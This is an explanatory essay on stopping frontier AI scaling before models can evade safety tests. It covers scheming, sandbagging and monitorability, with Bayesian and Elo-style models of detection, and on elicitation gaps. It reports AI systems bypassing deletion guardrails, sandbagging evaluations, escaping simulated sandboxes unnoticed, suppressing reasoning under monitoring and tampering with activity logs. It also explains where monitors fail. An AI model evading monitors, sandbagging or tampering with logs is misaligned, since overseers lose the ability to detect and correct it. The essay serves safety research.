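# Safety margins below the point where an AI model could evade its safety tests

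## Why stop before a model can evade its tests, and why leave a margin?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have improved them largely by scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. To find out whether a new model is dangerous, developers and outside evaluators use the detection tools of the time, which comprise evaluations, monitors and interpretability methods. Evaluations give the model set tasks and score the results. Monitors, which are often AI models themselves, check the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers. Interpretability methods examine the computations inside the model.

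Safety tests and monitoring work best on a model that does nothing to defeat them. A more capable model might recognise a test, do badly on purpose, or keep revealing reasoning out of the text that monitors read. Under one proposal for slowing frontier AI, developers would therefore stop scaling before their models could evade these checks reliably, and would not resume until the checks improved. Since nobody can measure exactly how close a model is to that point, they would have to leave a safety margin by stopping some distance before it.

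### Scheming

The proposal responds to a worry about what researchers call scheming. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches public sources for real incidents, uses the word to mean covertly pursuing misaligned goals, which are goals that conflict with what a model's developers intended. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives a longer definition that includes dishonesty, disabling oversight, and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

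People disagree about how likely scheming is. Those who expect it argue that if training leaves a model with goals its developers did not intend, and the model understands that developers retrain or withdraw models that display such goals, then behaving well under observation serves those goals, whatever they are. Sceptics reject one or other of these assumptions. They argue that training may not produce goals that stable or far-reaching, and that much of what looks like deceit in current models may be a clumsy shortcut to finishing the task.

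The incidents so far are compatible with both readings. *Scheming in the wild* describes coding agents that bypassed guardrails against deleting files, causing the loss of important files. It also cites experiments in which some models did worse on a test when a high score would have made developers less likely to select them for further development and deployment. The second finding is more worrying because it is a small-scale example of sandbagging. But responding to an incentive that experimenters set up is still far from maintaining a hidden aim through months of training and testing.

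More testing of the same kind may not settle whether a model is scheming. In *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion*, Guive finds it hard to think of any evaluation that would give substantial evidence either way, though he thinks interpretability does a little better. Seeing a model "thinking" about pretending to be aligned would be evidence of scheming, so by the laws of probability, not seeing such thoughts must be some evidence against it. That evidence may be weak, because it would not be very surprising if interpretability tools were too immature to reveal the thoughts of a scheming model.

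### What a clean result is worth

Guive's point has a simple mathematical form, which also explains why the ability to evade tests is a natural place to draw a line. Let *p* be the probability that someone gives to a model's being a schemer before seeing any results. Let *m* be the probability that a scheming model would get past all the detection tools. Assume, to keep things simple, that the tools never raise a false alarm about an honest model. If the results come back clean, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is scheming anyway:

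*P*(scheming | clean result) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

A sceptic might start at 1% and a worried colleague at 50%. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Chance that a schemer gets past the tools (*m*) | Sceptic, after a clean result | Worried colleague, after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 47% |
| 100% | 1% | 50% |

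When the tools catch nearly every schemer, a clean result brings the worried colleague down to about 1%, and the two can probably agree on what to do next. When a schemer would always get through, both end exactly where they began. The clean result may come from a safe model or from one that conceals what it is doing, and nobody can tell from the result which it was. (An alarm is different. On these assumptions it remains conclusive at any value of *m*; there are just fewer alarms.)

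The main attraction of holding AI scaling below the point of evasion is that it doesn't require people to agree on how likely scheming is. It keeps developers where evidence can still change the minds of people who disagree, rather than letting them reach a point where each side has only its prior opinion.

The table also complicates the proposal, because it shows evidence losing its value gradually as *m* rises. Where to put "the point at which a model can evade its tests" is therefore partly a decision about how much doubt to accept.

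In 2024, Anthropic sketched what a safety case might look like for a hypothetical future model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In this scenario, developers can no longer rule out that the model is able to deliberately underperform on its capability evaluations or undermine monitoring. They may have circumstantial evidence, or prior beliefs, that the model is not strategically deceptive, but they can no longer make the simpler argument that it could not deceive them if it tried.

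### Could it, and would it?

That simpler argument depends on separating a model's evasion capability, which is how well it could avoid being caught by a given set of detection tools if it tried, from its propensity, which is whether it would try. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a policy memorandum on testing AI for the US military and intelligence agencies, states that a model has to be capable of scheming before it schemes.

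So low capability is enough for reassurance, whatever the model's propensity. A highly capable model with no inclination to hide anything would also be safe in this respect, but nobody knows how to show that a model lacks that inclination. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, drew this contrast in the discussion of his essay *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), writing that concrete tests of capability were already possible and concrete tests of safety were not. Evaluators can test capability by telling the model to evade detection and seeing how far it gets, but to test propensity they have to catch it evading detection unprompted, in a setting it believes is real.

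A rule based on capability will halt some models that would never have deceived anyone. Its supporters accept this because the rule doesn't require them to measure how likely a model is to deceive.

### The line and the margin

We can picture evasion capability as a number line from 0 to 100. A model's position is *m* from the formula above, the percentage of attempts in which it would get past all the detection tools if it tried. The values marked here are only illustrative.

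```
                  safety margin
0             20                   50                                 100
|-------------|====================|----------------------------------|
       stopping point      evasion threshold
```

The evasion threshold, at 50 in the picture, is the level of evasion capability above which the detection tools are no longer reliable. A cautious developer might set this threshold much lower. The stopping point, at 20, is the measured score at which the developer stops scaling. The safety margin is the 30 points between the threshold and the stopping point.

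The threshold refers to what the model can really do, whereas the stopping point is a reading from a test. If the two always agreed, a developer could scale up to 49 and stop. The margin has to cover the ways in which they come apart, of which five matter most:

- **Elicitation gaps.** A test may draw less out of a model than better prompting, tools or training would, so that the true position lies to the right of the measured one.
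- **Later gains.** After the test, people may improve the model without any further scaling, through better scaffolding (the tools, memory and control software that let it act as an agent) or more inference-time compute (computation spent when the model is used).
- **Noise.** A test samples a limited number of tasks and attempts, and a second run would give a somewhat different score.
- **Jumps between checks.** Developers test checkpoints, saved versions of a model at particular stages of training, and capability may leap past the stopping point between one checkpoint and the next.
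- **Deliberate underperformance.** A model with evaluation awareness, the recognition that it is being tested, may sandbag the very test that measures its evasion capability.

Sandbagging is harder to account for than the first four errors, whose sizes someone could at least try to estimate from data. It may increase with the quantity the test is supposed to measure, which would make the result least reliable when that quantity is high and accuracy matters most.

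### Tools that wear out

A model's place on the line depends on the detection tools as well as on the model. The fullest study of how those tools may fail is *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It draws on a literature review, the team's own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit groups and universities. It covers five sources of information about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal workings, the form in which it stores memories, and training that aims to make it honest.

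UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a report whose central finding is that current oversight depends on properties of today's models that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. Many models reason in text that people can read. They also store memories and communicate with other systems in text, and their ability to game evaluations is limited. The report identifies more than twenty routes by which oversight could degrade. The summary notes that one is already visible in frontier models, which are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

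UK AISI judges that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. In a LessWrong forum post giving his personal view, Taylor calls current oversight "Not great, not terrible". He writes that models that deliberately misbehave usually get caught, and that when researchers build models with hidden goals, investigators can usually find the goals as long as the model is aware of them. Cases where the model is unaware are much harder, and they include the most difficult sandbagging models that researchers have built for practice.

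So even after a stopping rule halts scaling, a model can move to the right on the number line. Suppose a developer halts at 20 and then adopts a latent reasoning architecture, in which the model reasons in internal states instead of readable text. The developer loses one of the best sources of evidence, and a model of the same size may now be well past 50. The experts disagreed about whether such architectures will become dominant. They also disagreed about whether honeypots, controlled scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, yield meaningful evidence, which is a more technical version of the dispute about scheming.

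Such a shift could also go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of these properties. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers measure and report them, and in the executive summary they also call for forward projections, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire". A margin is one such argument. It holds for the tools it was measured against and needs to be measured again when the tools or the architecture change.

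The report's ratings of each route's likelihood and severity are expert judgements, and they cover only the period before AI systems fully automate AI research. They give good reason to expect the tools to weaken, but they don't show how fast, so they can't be used to calculate a margin.

### A proposal, so far

The idea of tying a halt to test results is several years old. *Coordinated Pausing* considered how developers could pause together once one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* defended responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits in advance to conditions for further scaling. He wanted to let evaluations control scaling where they can be trusted, and to be explicit about where they cannot.

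His critics made two objections that also apply to stopping before a model can evade its tests. One commenter feared that demanding concrete numbers would push the field towards whatever it can already measure, and that passing many tests would make everyone feel they understood more than they did. This is a strong objection here, because an evasion score is only as good as the evaluators' idea of how a model might evade. I think it is more a reason for a wide margin than for having no line, though a critic could fairly answer that no margin covers a method nobody has thought of. Another commenter, looking back at the start of 2025, thought companies were unlikely to pause alone because of voluntary commitments, and saw more hope in the same rules backed by international regulation.

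In March 2024, IDAIS, an international group of scientists, proposed a similar limit. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The last is to be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross the other lines. This limits capability, as the proposal requires. The signatories include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to the group's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. IDAIS also wanted methods for testing the red lines to exist before there was any meaningful risk of crossing them, but it did not specify a test score or a margin.

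No developer is publicly known to have adopted a rule of halting before a model can evade its safety tests, but OpenAI has moved in that direction. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and that the test for passing the first should focus on monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which is close to the reverse of a model's ability to evade tests. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed it on 1 October, but that pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила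 систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported. The proposed kind of halt would be based on a test score and come before any incident.

OpenAI also sets the thresholds in its plan on a different scale. It favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity tracks general ability, so two models with the same value could differ a good deal in how well they evade a monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal does not specify a value for the first threshold or how far below it a developer should stop.

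## How is a model's ability to evade detection measured?

Stopping scaling before models can evade their tests requires measuring their ability to evade, not just their general ability. Counting real cases of evasion isn't enough, because the count misses those nobody noticed, which are the ones that matter. UK AISI had this problem when it looked for cheating on its cybersecurity evaluations, and could say only that, "to the best of our knowledge", no model in its results had cheated undetected.

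To measure a model's ability to evade detection, researchers tell it to misbehave and hide it, show a monitor the record of its work, and compare the monitor's verdict with what they know happened. Much of this research is described as the study of monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect a model's misbehaviour.

### One model, several monitors

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) uses a typical set-up. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, gave AI agents an ordinary task, such as a programming exercise, and an unrelated side task to finish without alerting a monitor. The six main tasks take people from two minutes to several hours, and most of the nine side tasks are short. The monitor saw the main task and a transcript of the agent's work, but not the instruction to do the side task. It then rated from 0 to 1 how likely it was that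 the agent was doing something besides the main task.

A monitor could catch every evader by flagging every run. To prevent this, METR also ran the agents on the main tasks alone and set each alarm threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of these runs.

METR ranked the models by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in about half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Models with longer horizons were better at both hiding side tasks and spotting them. When the monitors couldn't read the agents' reasoning, the ratio between the agent's horizon and the monitor's seemed to predict how often the agent would finish the side task without being flagged. An agent with a one-hour horizon might therefore be above the evasion threshold with a weak monitor but well below it with a strong one.

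The result also depends on what the monitor can see. In runs where GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average if they saw only its actions and outputs, and 80% of the time if they could also read its reasoning. If these monitors were a developer's only tools, GPT-5 would be at 48 on the number line from 0 to 100 in the first case and at 20 in the second. The illustration put the stopping point at 20 and the threshold at 50. A developer who stopped at 20 and then lost access to readable reasoning would be two points short of the threshold, even though the model hadn't changed.

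The threshold can also rise. If the developer brings in a better monitor, models that used to get past the old one may not get past the new one, which would leave room to scale further.

These figures average over weak and strong monitors, so a developer using only its best monitor would probably do better. The gain from reading the reasoning was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 72% to 78%, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. METR first put the gain for GPT-5 at more than 50 percentage points, but corrected it to 28 in July 2026.

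A larger problem is that nobody had trained the agents for this, or worked hard on prompting them to conceal what they were doing. Most of them behaved very suspiciously, and clever concealment was rare. METR thinks that agents could do substantially better. The monitors could improve too, since they often noticed the odd behaviour but judged it too harmless to flag. Nobody knows which side would gain more from extra effort, so the experiment is better evidence that the relative strength of agent and monitor matters than it is of any one model's ability to evade detection.

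The strongest monitors mostly failed when the side task needed hardly any visible action. If an agent can work out an answer without showing its reasoning and then write a single number, even a perfect monitor will find very little in the transcript. METR wants to test this "silent computation" separately from the ability to act in an environment without drawing attention, since a model that sandbags may leave no visible trace.

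### The chance of detection as a curve

The idea of relative strength has a simple mathematical form, borrowed from chess. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game of this kind. If *E* is the evader's rating and *O* is the overseer's, then

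*P*(caught) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E* − *O*)/400))

The 400 is a chess convention. Its effect is that the odds change tenfold for every 400 points of difference.

| Evader's rating minus overseer's | Overseer catches the evader | Evader gets past (*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| −400 | 91% | 9% |
| −200 | 76% | 24% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +200 | 24% | 76% |
| +400 | 9% | 91% |

The value of *m* depends only on the difference between the model's score and its overseer's. If the evasion threshold is 50%, a model reaches it when the two scores are equal. The overseer has to score about 240 points higher to keep *m* at 20%, and about 380 points higher to keep it at 10%.

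The curve is also steeper when the two sides are closely matched. An evader that starts 400 points behind and gains 100 goes from 9% to 15%, while one that starts 50 behind and gains 100 goes from 43% to 57%. A developer who watches only the percentages while they are low could therefore underestimate how quickly they will rise later, even if the model's skill improves at a steady rate.

Engels and colleagues had a range of language models play the games in every pairing, then chose the ratings that best reproduced the results. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an evader. They plotted both against the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, as a rough measure of general ability. They expected each plot to be flat where models are too weak to play, rise as ability increases, and flatten again where extra ability no longer helps. A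 simple counting game showed this full pattern. For the games that resemble oversight, a straight line often fit the results well enough, and the slopes differed greatly between games.

| Game | The evader's aim | Evader's rating as general ability rises | Overseer's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide a secret role from five other players | Rises | Rises faster |
| Debate | Win over a judge | Flat | Rises |
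| Backdoor Code | Get a hidden flaw in a program past a reviewer | Rises steeply | Nearly flat |
| Wargames | Escape a fictional company's control in a role-play | Roughly flat | Rises |

The slopes matter for a developer who hopes to keep scaling by upgrading the monitor along with the model. Call the evader's slope *s*ₑ and the overseer's *s*ₒ. If both models gain Δ points of general ability, the difference in their game ratings changes by

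(*s*ₑ − *s*ₒ) × Δ

In Mafia this is negative, so upgrading both models makes detection easier. In Backdoor Code it is positive, so the overseer falls behind despite the upgrade. If the developer keeps the old monitor, perhaps because it is the last model anyone fully trusts, the change is *s*ₑ × Δ, which is never negative, so detection gets harder or at best stays the same.

The Backdoor Code result is less worrying than it sounds. A model won that game only if its flaw worked and the reviewer missed it. More capable models were better at producing working flaws, but no better at getting those flaws past the reviewer. The steep trend therefore comes from programming skill. Because the score combines programming skill with concealment, a developer can't tell from it which of the two has improved.

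Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight succeeds when the model is 400 points ahead of its first overseer in general ability. They allowed for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, and chose the chain length that worked best. The estimated success rates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for Debate. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so its higher rate doesn't show that oversight works better there.

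I wouldn't take these percentages as a forecast for a real model. The experimenters produced the evasive behaviour by prompting, their code samples were simpler than real attacks, and describing an escape in a role-play is much easier than carrying one out. The shape of the curve is more useful than the fitted values. It also fits METR's finding fairly naturally, since the logarithm of a ratio of two time horizons is the difference between their logarithms, which is like the difference between two ratings.

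### A recent reading from a simulated sandbox

Newer models have done much better at evasion, at least against a limited monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the properties that UK AISI has tracked in its pre-deployment tests since May. It concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

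The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) gives results from an experiment in which models tried to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach and do. A monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off the alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%.

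The 45% covers only the attempts Mythos 5.2 actually made, and it refused to take part in 64% of its runs. Counting every run, it got out unnoticed about 16% of the time. Someone who wants to know how often the model would do this when asked should include the refusals. A stopping rule based on capability should exclude them, because a refusal doesn't show how well the model could evade the monitor if it tried. But if the model tended to refuse the harder or more alarming versions of the task, the remaining attempts were easier than average, and 45% is too high.

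The other 55% poses a similar difficulty. An attempt counted only if the model left the sandbox without raising an alarm, so the other attempts may include some that never got out and some that the monitor caught. Part of the rise from below 15% could come from models getting better at leaving sandboxes, as happened with the flaws in Backdoor Code.

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, which suits a test of what the model can do when nothing holds it back. However, the sandbox was weak and the monitor was restricted. A model's failure to get past weak tools is good evidence that it would fail against stronger ones, but success doesn't show how it would do against everything a developer has. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially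 where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

The newest model in the test, code-named DERWENT, scored 32%, well above the earlier models but below Mythos 5.2, so the score does not rise with every release. UK AISI has not disclosed who developed DERWENT.

### Longer reasoning and stronger monitors

A developer who wants a lower evasion score can try to make the model easier to read or the monitor better at reading it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, studies both approaches. It describes monitorability as depending on both the model and the monitor, as METR's results also suggest. In its example, a model faithfully explains its reasoning in French, but the monitor can't use the information because it can't process French.

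Their score multiplies two rates:

score = (share of target cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it leaves alone)

A monitor that gets 90% right on each count scores 0.81. One that decides by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Guan and colleagues chose this measure because some common alternatives change when misbehaviour becomes rarer, even if the monitor is just as good, which would make comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates unreliable.

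They also needed cases where they knew the right answer. Sometimes they could infer it from the result. For example, a model that passes the tests on an impossible programming task must have cheated. For some mathematics and physics problems, experts listed the known ways to reach the solution, and the monitor had to find signs of one of them in the model's reasoning.

Other tests change one thing about a question and check whether the model's answers change. Suppose a model picks option D on 25% of questions, and on 85% once the question includes a hint that D is correct. The hint must account for at least 60 of every 100 answers, although nobody can tell which 60. Since 60 is about 71% of 85, the monitor gets a full score for sensitivity if it detects the hint's influence in at least 71% of the cases where the model chose D. Tests like this don't require the model to misbehave, which will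 be useful if better-behaved models give evaluators fewer real examples of misbehavior.

Guan and colleagues found that models were generally easier to monitor when they wrote longer chains of thought. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. A developer could often make monitoring easier, while keeping roughly the same ability, by switching to a smaller model that reasons for longer. Guan and colleagues call the downside of this switch, mainly extra computation, a "monitorability tax".

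When a weak monitor watched a strong agent, giving the monitor more inference-time compute also improved its detection, and detection improved faster if the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought. On the curve, this improvement corresponds to a higher overseer rating. A developer who has reached the stopping point may therefore be able to regain some margin without changing the model. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped, though this finding is preliminary.

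Guan and colleagues checked whether their evaluations could detect when a model had become harder to read. They trained one model to write reasoning that revealed little, and its score fell sharply. When they penalised another model only for mentioning three topics, just one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop, so a smaller set could easily have missed the change.

Most of these evaluations don't ask the model to hide anything, so a high score shows that the model is easy to monitor when it isn't trying to avoid the monitor. Evasion capability is how well it can avoid the monitor when it tries. OpenAI's tests of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, showed the difference. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and even harder when researchers told it to evade monitoring.

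Astra's behavior also weakens the case for relying on longer reasoning. When researchers told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning at all. Choosing a high setting therefore doesn't guarantee that the monitor will have anything to read. How quickly evasion could improve depends partly on how well models can control their written reasoning or do without it. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网.

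### Tools the scores leave out

No monitor in these experiments had access to the model's internal states. METR's monitors read transcripts, UK AISI's checked actions, OpenAI's read what the model wrote and did, and the overseers in the games saw only the play. The scores therefore measure evasion of only some of a developer's detection tools. They leave out interpretability, which might still work on a model that has learned not to write down its reasoning. Guan and colleagues note that their framework could easily include internal states, and OpenAI is investigating ways to monitor them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR is exploring probes that would detect from a model's internal activity that it is reasoning about being tested.

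*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. The scores deal almost entirely with monitoring. An investigator with a week to study the logs might find something an automated monitor missed, although the harm may already be done by then. The tests also generally assume that the monitor receives an accurate record, but 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own activity logs. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

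Leaving a tool out of the test makes a model look better at evasion than it would be against the full set, which would lead a developer to stop too early. Assuming that an interpretability tool fails independently of the monitor is not a reliable correction, because the combined evasion rate depends on how often both fail on the same attempt. Suppose a model gets past the monitor in 20% of attempts and past the interpretability tool in 50%. If the two fail independently, the model gets past both in 10% of attempts. If every attempt that gets past the monitor also gets past the interpretability tool, the rate is 20%, and if they never fail on the same attempt, it is zero.

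The answer depends on how much the tools' blind spots overlap. Guan and colleagues suggest studying this for monitors that see different parts of a model's output, and the same measurement would be needed for interpretability tools. Without it, a cautious developer would assume the interpretability tool adds nothing and use the 20% figure.

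## How much more can a model do than a test shows?

An evasion score depends on the instructions, tools and computing budget that the evaluators gave the model. A model that scores 20 might have scored 30 on the same day with better instructions. A year later, the same model might score 40 with better software around it.

Even if a model does not deliberately underperform, the safety margin has to cover both the elicitation gap, which is the capability the test failed to bring out, and the capability gains that come after the test.

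### Recovering a capability that is known to exist

An elicitation gap is hard to measure because evaluators know what the model did but not what it could have done. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding models' capabilities on purpose and then trying to recover them.

The researchers took a language model that was good at a task and trained it to do its best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the model's full performance without the password by fine-tuning it, which means giving a finished model a short period of extra training. They could compare the results of each method with the model's known performance when given the password.

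| What the evaluators have | What they do | How much they recover |
|---|---|---|
| Good worked examples | Train the model to imitate them | Nearly everything on most tasks, often with a single example where answers are long; multiple-choice questions need a few hundred |
| Examples from a weaker model | Train the model to imitate them | More than the weaker model can do, but often far less than the ceiling |
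| No good examples, but a way to recognise right answers | Reward the model for right answers | Most of the hidden ability in writing and criticising code; much less in mathematics when the model's first attempts are very poor |

Fine-tuning a model on more examples doesn't make up for poor ones. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for some dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, which may have failed to reveal everything Claude 3 could do. Training with rewards can also fail, because the model must produce some right answers by chance before any can be rewarded, and a small model imitating bad mathematics rarely does.

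Training a model on one locked subject often unlocked others too, even when each had its own password, which was a better result than the researchers expected. Evaluators may therefore not need examples of everything they are worried about, but they do need some from the locked area, because training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest.

These models were small by today's standards, and their hidden skills were probably easy to reach, since the locking trained them to perform well whenever the password appeared. In a toy version of the experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock. The experiments also did not measure what a model could gain from tools or agent software. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) used the same approach, scoring elicitation methods on capabilities the models were known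 to have.

### Tests that stop too soon

A more ordinary cause of the elicitation gap is that the model runs out of tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes. Evaluators usually limit how many it can use in each attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised this limit for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. They also summarised the model's earlier work when its memory filled up, and let it submit new answers after a failed one. For five of the benchmarks, they calculated the average gain over the largest token limit that published tests typically use.

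| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
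| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models. The two software benchmarks gained little, but their usual budgets were already large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who tests coding with 1 million tokens will therefore substantially underestimate the model, while one who uses 16 million will underestimate it very little. HealthBench scores levelled off within a very small budget.

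Cybersecurity tests show some of the largest effects. UK AISI estimated the best models' time horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. No model limited to fewer than 30 million tokens completed one simulated attack on a computer network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

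UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found a simple pattern in its results. Each time the budget doubled, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points. If *S*₀ is the score at a budget *T*₀, and *b* is the gain per doubling, then the score at a larger budget *T* is roughly

*S*(*T*) = *S*₀ + *b* × log₂(*T* / *T*₀)

UK AISI illustrates what this could mean for a safety decision with a hypothetical model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 points. If evaluators stopped at 10 million tokens, they would record about 17.5% and miss the other 12.5 points. The linear trend must eventually end, but UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks with up to 100 million tokens and still expected more inference-time compute to improve the results.

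A developer can reduce this part of the gap by plotting the score against the token budget and raising the budget until the curve flattens. At 50 million tokens, UK AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive one. The total cost grows with the number of tasks and repeats, but it should be affordable for a company that trains frontier models. A flat curve doesn't quite prove that the model can do no better, because a limit on time or steps can also flatten it.

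A developer who measures the gap on an old model and applies it to a new one will probably leave too small a safety margin. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. UK AISI found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

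### Gains that arrive after the test

To compare later improvements with scaling itself, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing power *C*, and someone then improves its score with a new technique. Let *C*′ be the computing power that the developer would have needed to reach the improved score by training a bigger model instead. Then

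compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

In one example, Davidson and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on a set of programming problems. GPT-3.5, inside an agent program that let it test solutions and search for better ones, beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train, so the agent program improved GPT-3.5's results more than a tenfold increase in training compute did. It also used about 80 times as much inference-time compute per problem. Still, if a developer had stopped at GPT-3.5 to avoid GPT-4's ability on these problems, someone could have reached that ability by adding the agent program, without training a larger model.

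Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. But they took their figures from other people's papers, which tend to describe techniques that worked, and the benefits were often narrow. One model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools had a gain of more than 20 on factual and mathematical questions but none on translation, even though it had a translator. Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one known to be dangerous.

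METR (2024) tried to measure how much of the improvement comes from the developer and how much an outsider could add. On 195 fairly easy agent tasks, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded about 5% of the time. OpenAI's fine-tuning raised this to about 30%. METR then put considerable effort into better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose between possible actions, and reached 38%. This last increase was too small to rule out chance.

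This is fairly reassuring about models that a competent developer has already turned into agents, but much less so about raw checkpoints, where a test could miss most of what the finished model will do. Elicitation guidelines from METR (2024) therefore aim to measure what a model could do with a plausible amount of later improvement.

More recent studies disagree about how much scaffolding matters. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a preregistered comparison of five models in three scaffolds, using questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points on the harder questions but only 3 on the easier ones. These figures exclude runs spoiled by a software fault. If those runs count as wrong answers, the differences are 14 and 13 points. Starace had predicted that more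 capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but his results did not support this.

METR (2026) found almost no effect when it replaced its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. It repeatedly resampled the results at random and estimated time horizons from each resample. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would give. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon either.

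Part of the disagreement may come from what each study compared. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check the agent's work, whereas METR's test tasks leave the agent on its own. Starace used an existing basic scaffold without changes. Its tools differed from those of the other two, which may explain some of the difference. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for its cyber tests, and the score rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

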